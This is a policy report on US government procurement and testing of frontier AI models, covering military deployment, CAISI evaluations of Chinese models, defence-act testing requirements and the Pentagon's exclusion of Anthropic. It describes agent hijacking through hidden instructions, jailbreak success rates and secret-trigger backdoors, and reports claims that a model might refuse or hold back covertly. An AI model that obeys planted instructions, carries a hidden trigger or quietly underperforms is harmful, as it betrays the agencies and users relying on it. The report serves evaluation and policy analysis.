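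Commanders were already using a frontier model in combat by then. During the US campaign against Iran, Central Command used Claude through Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. The system generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Mistakes in a target list can kill civilians, so a model might have to meet a much stricter standard for targeting than for filling in travel forms. Its accreditation would not distinguish between these uses, because the Impact Level depends on the data and not on how the model is used.

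### When the vendor updates the model

Vendors replace their models every few months, and a new version can behave differently from the one the buyer examined. In July 2025, around the time of xAI's award, an update to the public version of Grok led it to produce racist and antisemitic comments, as Albon noted. A similar change in a military version could get past accreditors, because the update would not make the servers less secure.

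The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. On 5 June the president signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which again called for deployment within about a month. One of the memorandum's four pillars is "assurance", meaning that AI should be reliable, controllable and lawful. But Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum named no office to provide assurance and directed no money to it.

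ChatGPT's slow arrival on GenAI.mil suggests that the 30-day rule was not yet standard practice in the summer of 2026. The rule may be easier to follow for updates, once a vendor has an accredited system. The department is also trying to shorten accreditation, and Edwards reports that it is piloting AI agents to do some of the compliance paperwork for an authority to operate. This could free security staff for harder questions, provided they check what the agents write.

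### What military testers need to find out

CAISI's testers mostly want to know what a model could do for an attacker. A military buyer also needs to know whether it helps soldiers and staff do their jobs, so the two can judge the same behaviour differently. If a model refuses to discuss how a nerve agent spreads, a civilian evaluator may count the refusal as a working safeguard, but it makes the model less useful to an officer planning how to protect a base.

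The most detailed public account of what the military wants to measure comes from the Mystic Depot programme. The Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, opened it to bidders on 11 March 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), the agencies wanted an "evaluation harness" and a set of government benchmarks to run on it. The harness is software that connects to any vendor's model, gives it a fixed set of tasks, and records and scores the results. It has to work on unclassified systems, in classified clouds, and on computers with no outside connection. It should also take in new models automatically and keep monitoring them, which would help the agencies deal with model updates.

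The benchmarks are meant to measure mission performance. Executive Gov reported that bidders had to propose ways to identify the abilities a mission requires, break them into measurable tasks and define what counts as a good score. For example, a designer might divide the job of supplying a brigade into reading stock reports, noticing a shortage and drafting a request. Open models, which anyone can download and run, would provide the baseline. The benchmarks also had to resist gaming, such as a vendor training its model on the test questions.

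The harness should simulate overloaded or failing networks, because a model that performs well over a fast connection may be useless when an enemy is jamming the link. It should also run automated attacks on the model. For example, an enemy might hide an instruction in a document that it expects US analysts to feed to their software.

The agencies also wanted to test whether people working with models do better than either people or models working alone, according to *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026). Suppose analysts correctly identify 70% of the vehicles in a set of photographs, and a model identifies 85%. If analysts using the model score 80%, it has helped them, but they are sometimes overruling it when it is right. If they score 85% and repeat all of its errors, they have probably stopped checking it, which researchers call automation bias. Kane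 and Chaudhry think frontier models increase this danger because their fluent writing and precise coordinates make their recommendations look well founded.

Some military decisions are harder to test in this way. In *WarTalk*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode, Ike Harris, who runs the Frontier Security Institute, discusses strategic problems that no one can repeat, such as negotiations with Iran. A benchmark can simulate such a problem many times, but its designers have to guess how the other side would react.

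Bidders had less than two weeks, until 24 March, to respond. Neither agency appears to have announced a winner or published a benchmark since then. This silence is only weak evidence that the programme has stalled, because work on top secret tasks could well continue without publicity. The Pentagon had already tried to buy AI testing in 2022, when the JAIC, a predecessor of the CDAO, announced purchase agreements worth up to $15 million each with 79 vendors of testing services. Four years later the department was still looking for a common harness, so those agreements had probably not produced one.

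### Cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in combat or in trials. The office oversees tests in which troops use equipment in realistic conditions, and it reports to the defense secretary and Congress. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, according to a memo that DefenseScoop quoted. The office had 94 people at the time, 82 of them civilians. According to Military Times (2025), Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops.

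GAO later examined the effects of the cuts in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office's authorised civilian posts, as listed in the appendix, add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. The unit that assesses cyber security, whose work is probably the closest to AI, fell from ten posts to five and then rose to nine. The office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. GAO lists several factors behind that drop in its covering letter, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it.

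In August 2026, members of the Senate and House armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts, in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). They use a higher starting figure of 126 posts, from another part of the audit, and do not mention the partial recovery. They quote GAO's findings that remaining staff had to take on programmes outside their expertise and that, for about two months, staff could not use the central database of test results because the order had ended the contract with the institute that runs it. GAO concluded that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings had increased. The lawmakers also complained that the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website.

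The audit covered weapon programmes in general, and the office would not normally test a chatbot that drafts memos. The office's losses matter when a frontier model is part of a targeting system or a weapon. The auditors also noted a concern that the armed services might be using rapid prototyping to avoid operational tests. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the fast purchasing routes. GAO has suggested considering whether the law should explicitly require oversight of such programmes, and of classified ones.

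### What the fiscal 2026 defence act requires

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, nine days after the Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil. The Act has two main sections on securing AI and one on assessing it.

| Section | Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity | Mid-June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on current AI security | 31 August 2026 |
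| 1513 | Progress update on security rules for AI contractors | Mid-June 2026 |
| 1533 | Team to oversee the assessment of AI models | 1 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Standard framework for assessing models | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assessment of all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

The policy under section 1512 must address threats specific to AI, such as jailbreaks, tampering and instructions hidden in a model's input, according to the text of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) in ETO AGORA, a public database of AI laws. Section 1513 will require contractors to protect their models' weights, source code and training data, with the strictest rules for the most capable systems. The secretary must also weigh the benefits of these rules against how much they would slow AI development.

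Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write the security rules into its procurement regulation, which does not normally govern other transaction agreements. But the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) also allows "other similar action" and covers any company with a "contract or other agreement". The department can therefore apply the rules to companies like OpenAI by putting the same terms into their other transaction agreements.

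The most important provision for testing is *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (ETO AGORA, 2025). It requires a framework with performance standards, test procedures and periods for validating models, and with closer scrutiny for riskier uses. The framework must also let the department use other agencies' assessments, which could include CAISI's. A system counts as "major" if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or the department's own business, and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil probably qualifies. Systems used only for research or testing do not, so the requirement does not cover a prototype until the department deploys it.

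The chief of the CDAO heads the assessment team, although his office also buys the models. The other members come from the armed services, the military commands and the department's technology offices. The act does not name the operational test office as a member, though the secretary may add it. Congress has tried to protect that office in section 904 of the act, which requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office's duties.

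Another section of the act bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but allows case-by-case waivers, according to CRS's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The act also requires the intelligence agencies to track how safe and effective their AI systems are and to set testing standards for common uses, Lawfare noted. Sections 1512 and 1533 provide for reports or briefings to congressional committees but do not require publication, so the public may not learn whether the department met its 2026 deadlines.

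### Speed and testing

Pentagon officials argue that they have to adopt AI faster than their adversaries can adapt. One of them told Vincent that the department was moving at "wartime speed". They also say that using several vendors keeps the department from depending on one company. Frequent model updates also support their case, because the vendor would have replaced a model by the time a year-long test of it ended. Even Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed sooner.

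Kane and Chaudhry object that the department added vendors without adding enough evaluators, computing infrastructure or legal staff. They cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which frontier models gave invented answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions. Those results date from early 2025 and do not cover the models the Pentagon was buying in 2026, but the wide range is still a good reason to test each model on the task it will do. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that haste can be counterproductive, because soldiers will avoid a system if no one has worked out how it fails. The department missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a sponsor of a bill on AI contractors, told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails" (*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand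 its oversight*, 2026).

The critics are right that the department signed the classified-network agreements before its assessment rules were in place. Its assessment framework was not due for another 13 months, and the deadline for assessing major systems was 20 months away. Individual offices may have tested their models thoroughly in the meantime, but they had no common standard. The department may not have to slow down to fix this. In December 2025 GAO found that the department's test policies often failed to follow leading practices, such as involving testers early, which can make a programme faster as well as safer. By August 2026 the department had addressed none of GAO's 13 recommendations, according to the lawmakers' letter.

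A working test harness could make the 30-day rule much less risky. With benchmarks already in place, testers could run them on a new model within days of its release. The department could first let staff use the model for unclassified paperwork, and keep it out of targeting systems until it had passed harder tests with the people who would use it.

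## What test results tell a buyer, and how they reach one

The same test result can mean different things to an evaluator looking for danger and a buyer looking for reliable work. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested whether Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

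For an evaluator, one success in ten is worrying, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. For a government office that wants the model to look for weaknesses in its own network, the same result means a tool that fails nine times in ten. The two best publicly released models in earlier tests completed the attack six and seven times out of ten, which makes them both more dangerous if misused and more attractive to that office. The figures are only a rough guide for either reader, since the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

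### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers run a model on 300 independent trials of a task and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)^300. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. For any n trials without a failure, the bound is approximately 3/n.

An office that uses the model 100,000 times a day could still see 1,000 failures a day without contradicting the test result. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials without a failure are too few to show that. Testers would need about 30,000 such trials to lower the upper bound to ten failures a day. A single failure among the original 300 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

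The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is hard to arrange when someone is trying to make the model fail. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack the Chinese model GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. CAISI defines hijacking as hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. None of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 held out for fewer rounds than the closed American models did. The second test matters more to a buyer who expects capable attackers.

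Assuming that failures are independent is a problem for the same reason. An attacker who finds one message that works can send it to thousands of copies of the model, so failures may occur all at once. The bound also stops applying when the vendor updates the model, because the 300 trials were run on a version the buyer no longer uses.

### The routes from tester to buyer

No public rule requires a federal buyer to read a CAISI result before signing a contract. Several channels can inform buyers, though some carry testing methods instead of results.

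Test results reach buyers most directly through joint testing. CAISI lists the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies among its evaluation partners. Experts who join a test or the TRAINS Taskforce learn about the model firsthand, but they are probably security specialists and seldom the officials who sign contracts. A purchasing office may ask its own department's experts what they found, but no published rule entitles it to an answer.

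CAISI's partnership with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and runs shared services for the federal government, is aimed at buyers. The two signed a memorandum in March 2026 to improve testing on USAi, a platform GSA offers agencies for free to try out and adopt AI models. More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026).

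Under the memorandum, CAISI gives GSA tools and advice on choosing benchmarks, interpreting scores and testing models in real federal work. GSA also promises guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that the work will include tools for measuring performance after deployment, which would help agencies deal with model updates. Agencies may use these resources to run their own tests, but neither announcement mentions a duty to use them or any access to CAISI's results on unreleased models.

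In July 2026, NIST opened another channel, the AI Technology Evaluation, which is run by a different division from CAISI. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on data that no developer has seen. It will publish the scores, with measures of uncertainty, on a public leaderboard that any buyer can consult. Outsiders can also submit their own data and task and have NIST measure leading models on them, which may be the most useful feature for a buyer. Participation is open, so an agency could in principle use the programme to compare products on its own work. NIST (2026) intends to make the programme secure enough for sensitive but unclassified operational data.

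The programme still covers too little to inform most purchases. It started with results from one model on three tasks: image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). It will grow in four phases without fixed dates. NIST warns readers in its *FAQs* not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and says a score is not an endorsement.

NIST released a draft method, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, in August 2026 for organisations that would rather build their own tests. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the framework has four stages and lets each organisation combine test events to suit its aims.

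Two April 2025 memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, come closest to requiring agencies to consult CAISI's test results. M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it, tell civilian agencies to test "high-impact" systems before use and monitor them afterwards. These are systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must have its own test results but need not consult CAISI's. The memoranda exempt national security systems, including the Pentagon's classified networks.

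Agency officials told GAO that early testing and continuous evaluation are among their main problems when buying AI. They buy it as a service, with the vendor continuously supplying its capabilities and outputs. A GSA checklist could help them plan a test, but someone still has to rerun the test whenever the service changes.

### Why results get stuck

Some buyers cannot see certain test results. The June 2026 order made the government's new cyber benchmarking classified, so purchasing staff without security clearances cannot access it. Budd read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order gives civilian purchasing offices no comparable way to obtain them. Pentagon buyers are better placed because the NSA is part of their department and many of them have clearances, but they are not guaranteed access either.

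Company secrets are another obstacle to sharing test results with buyers. A developer whose plans leaked to a purchasing office could withdraw from its testing agreement with CAISI. In March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If these methods work, testers might be able to give buyers a score without exposing the model.

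Even when a buyer gets a result, it may describe a different product from the one being bought. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the capabilities of versions of three American models with system-level safeguards, such as filters, switched off, but turned the safeguards on for its security tests. A buyer who combines the two sets of scores may wrongly assume that the same version earned both.

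Smaller differences in setup can also change results. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and cautioned that the developers' online services might give different results, especially on security. For the mathematics tests, it gave models a prompt recommended by GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. An agency that installs a model with its own instructions and filters has, in effect, created another version, which needs at least a short test of its own.

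Developers may also fear losing contracts if they are candid with testers. A company that hands over a model without safeguards, and helps testers find the model's worst behaviour, creates a record that a cautious purchasing officer could use against it. No public evidence shows that a developer has held back for this reason, but the fear would be reasonable after June 2026, when a reported weakness in Anthropic's safeguards led the Commerce Department to restrict two of its models. Developers might show CAISI less if it sent every finding straight to buyers, but if it sends none, buyers have to rediscover the same flaws or live with them.

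Sometimes indecision keeps test results from reaching buyers. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, reports that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. This is one former official's account, but the dates are consistent with it. Use of DeepSeek's models took off in January 2025, and CAISI published its first report on them on 30 September.

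### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI's reports on Chinese models avoid most of these obstacles, because the models are free to download and CAISI has made its findings public. The reports are the clearest case of government test results being used in an argument about purchasing. CAISI published five between September 2025 and July 2026, the last with UK AISI. The two July reports appeared after officials had reportedly told CAISI to pause publication, so the pause either exempted Chinese models or was incomplete.

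| Published | Model | Capability | Security, safeguards or censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Much easier to hijack and jailbreak than US models |
| Dec 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Heavy censorship in Chinese, much less in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the US frontier | No results given |
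| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to a US model released in December 2025 | Mixed |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Well below the best US models on cyber tasks | Safeguards did not stop cyberattacks |

The September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap in security was much wider. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests,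 compared with 8% for the American models.

A buyer should treat these two security findings differently. An employee who asks a model for help with a crime is a fairly small worry for most offices, which have other ways to discipline staff. Hijacking matters to any agency that lets an AI agent read incoming email, even if all its staff are honest.

CAISI combines a model's many scores into one, as in its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It treats models like students and benchmark tasks like exam questions, giving each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability. On the scale CAISI publishes, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) gave V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. That gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves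 half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

This overall score is useful for tracking how far China is behind, but much less useful for choosing a product. V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A buyer who needs only the mathematics could reasonably choose V4 Pro, which is cheaper, if security requirements allowed it.

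DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. CAISI fixed its list in advance and included two benchmarks with unpublished questions. The model may have seen some of the public questions in training, or DeepSeek may have picked tests that suited it. Either way, the gap is a good reason for buyers not to rely on a vendor's own scores.

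GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused when they gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits, with no stated bad purpose. UK AISI and CAISI found much the same with Kimi K3. A security team that writes exploits to test its own systems might see a model's willingness to do such tasks as an advantage.

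The reports also include CAISI's scores for some American models as comparisons. CAISI rarely publishes such scores, and they could help a government office compare those models. In the report on GLM-5.2, a model from a Beijing company, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored higher than GPT-5.5 at building exploits (57% to 41%) but lower on a set of hacking puzzles (66% to 71%).

### Criticisms of the reports

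Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the 2025 results as a sales argument. He called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report a political "hit piece". Hartford makes models without safeguards and has an obvious stake in open models, but several of his points are specific enough to check.

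He argues that CAISI blurred the difference between sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China and running a downloaded copy, which sends nothing to DeepSeek. He is right about the privacy risk, but a downloaded copy can still be hijacked by malicious instructions in the user's own email or documents. He also says the report contains no evidence of a backdoor (hidden behaviour that someone planted in the model). NIST does not claim to have found one in its summary of the findings.

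Hartford objects that outsiders cannot reproduce results from private benchmarks. This is a real drawback, but the V4 Pro comparison suggests why CAISI uses them. He is wrong that CAISI tested no other open models, since one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, has open weights. He has a better case for testing more open models, such as Meta's Llama, which would help separate weaknesses of Chinese models from weaknesses of open models in general.

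Lutnick's language is good evidence that the department wanted a particular conclusion, but CAISI's later reports are some evidence that its staff did not simply supply it. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open models, a finding that favors the model's Chinese vendor.

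Another complaint is that CAISI now publishes too little. In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The 2026 reports have no such figures. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why they were missing, since the White House's AI Action Plan tells CAISI to study this and publish as appropriate. The omission matters most to buyers who would use a model to summarise news or answer questions from the public. It also makes it hard to check broad claims, such as the Just Security article's claim that ideological alignment is deepening with every new Chinese model. Kimi K2 Thinking's fairly low score in English does not fit that claim.

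### Bills to keep Chinese models out of government

Lawmakers began trying to ban Chinese models before CAISI published anything about them. In February 2025 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a bill to remove DeepSeek's app from government devices, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025). TechRadar's *New bill could see DeepSeek and Chinese AI models banned* noted that the Commerce Department and the Navy had banned DeepSeek by that summer. If the former State Department official is right, CAISI had relevant results for part of this time, but Congress could not read them.

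The U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) is broader. It would require the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which deals with risks in government supply chains, to list any AI that a foreign adversary produces or develops. The House version gives the council 60 days to draw up the list and 180 days to publish it, with updates every 180 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *No Adversarial AI Act (HR 4142) was introduced to House of Representatives*. Agencies could not buy or use listed AI, with exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. The defence act for fiscal 2026 already has a similar ban for the Pentagon.

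Gottheimer and Representative Nick LaLota went further on 1 October 2026 with the China FIREWALL Act. According to MeriTalk, it would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Senator Tom Cotton wants contractors to avoid the models too. Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* quotes a letter in which he argued that Chinese models might contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances".

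These measures depend on where a model comes from, so a good test result would not get a Chinese model off the list. Cotton's argument is the best defence of that approach. The 3/n calculation works for random failures, but someone who plants a backdoor can make it respond only to a secret phrase, which 30,000 clean trials might never include. The Just Security article cites a less deliberate example from the security company CrowdStrike. When prompts to DeepSeek-R1 mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, the likelihood of severe security flaws in its code rose by as much as half. Testers who used only ordinary programming requests would have missed this.

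The Just Security article opposes a rushed ban, partly because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. This is a strong objection to a nationwide ban but a weaker one to a purchasing rule, since agencies control their own devices. The article also objects that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to companies and allied governments, which applies to both. It proposes that NIST write voluntary testing standards that could later become contract terms. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive unclassified information, SP 800-171, became binding on defence contractors this way. If the testing standards did too, buyers would have a reason to consult test results for every model, including American ones.

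Politicians have also treated both low and high capability scores as reasons for concern about Chinese models. Lutnick used DeepSeek's poor performance as a reason to avoid it. According to a CNBC report relayed by Slashdot, Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, called it "highly alarming" that a Chinese model could reportedly match leading American ones on some cyber tasks. Neither a low score nor a high one would have made a Chinese model acceptable to them, which suggests that they used the tests to support a decision made on other grounds.

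Any of these bans would be hard to enforce. SecurityWeek noted in 2025 that nobody knew how much AI from adversary countries federal agencies were using. Some of it may be inside other products. For example, the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have both built in models from the Chinese company Z.ai. An agency could be using a Chinese model through an American vendor without having chosen it, and would have to ask the vendor to find out.

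## The exclusion of Anthropic from Pentagon contracts

In March 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic, an American developer whose Claude models military commanders were already using, from its contracts. Anthropic had refused a contract term that would have let the military use Claude for anything the law allows. The Pentagon issued two exclusions, each under a different law meant to keep risky suppliers out of government systems. A federal court in California struck down one in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

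### The "all lawful uses" term

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The usage policy for this work allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

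At first, the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem. While the limits were in force, one of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the CDAO signed its agreement with the company in July 2025.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked for an "all lawful uses" term, which lets the military and its contractors use a model for any lawful purpose, even if the vendor's own policy forbids it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put such a term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

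The two sides were closer on the uses themselves than their dispute suggests. In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's restrictions would have limited the department little in practice. The harder question was who would decide unclear cases. For example, analysts might lawfully buy location records and use a model to turn them into profiles of thousands of Americans. The government's lawyers could approve this under the Pentagon's term, but it might still break the contract under Anthropic's policy.

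Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI makes possible some kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, given the harm a mistake could cause.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as too dangerous to use or as indispensable.

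Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within days, agencies including the General Services Administration, the Treasury and the State Department began cutting off Claude.

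Anthropic received the formal notices on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The two laws

One notice cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress first passed in the defence act for fiscal 2011 because it feared that global supply chains exposed the Pentagon's networks to attack. The other cited 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law, in September 2025.

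| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary | Executive agencies generally |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest kind of harm listed | Subverting a national security system | Manipulating technology the law covers, or the data on it |
| Court that ruled | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

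Anthropic had to bring two cases because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). It filed both on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the § 3252 designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. On 8 April, a D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war was the campaign against Iran, in which Central Command was using Claude.

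### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon worried that Claude might fail soldiers during an operation because of limits Anthropic had set. In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat if it believed the military had crossed one of those limits. An officer under attack has no time to ask a company for an exception, but Michael said in a later declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time to seek one.

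Two incidents seemed to support him. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation when speaking to a military software vendor.

During the California case, the government stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use and focused on future versions. It argued that a company with strong moral objections to some military work could train its next model to hold back, and that the Pentagon might not notice. Justice Department lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The argument has some merit, because a model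 might refuse only in a rare situation that testers could easily fail to include in their trials.

Few outside groups took the Pentagon's side in court, but Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, did. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. He thought Lin had given this too little weight.

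### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic replied that the laws are aimed at sabotage, and that it had stated its objections openly, whereas a saboteur would have signed the contract and hidden the changes. Its staff testified that once a partner installs Claude on a military system, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it. The government did not dispute this evidence.

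A much simpler remedy would have been to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

Anthropic's other main argument was that the government was punishing it for speech. During the talks, Amodei had written and given interviews about AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump's order called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". The company also pointed out that officials had not acted as if they feared it, since Michael kept trying to close a deal after calling the company a hostile party in his memo.

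### Why the courts disagreed

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She read § 3252 as covering covert acts by an adversary, and found no basis for thinking that Anthropic would commit one. She reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on a contract term. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

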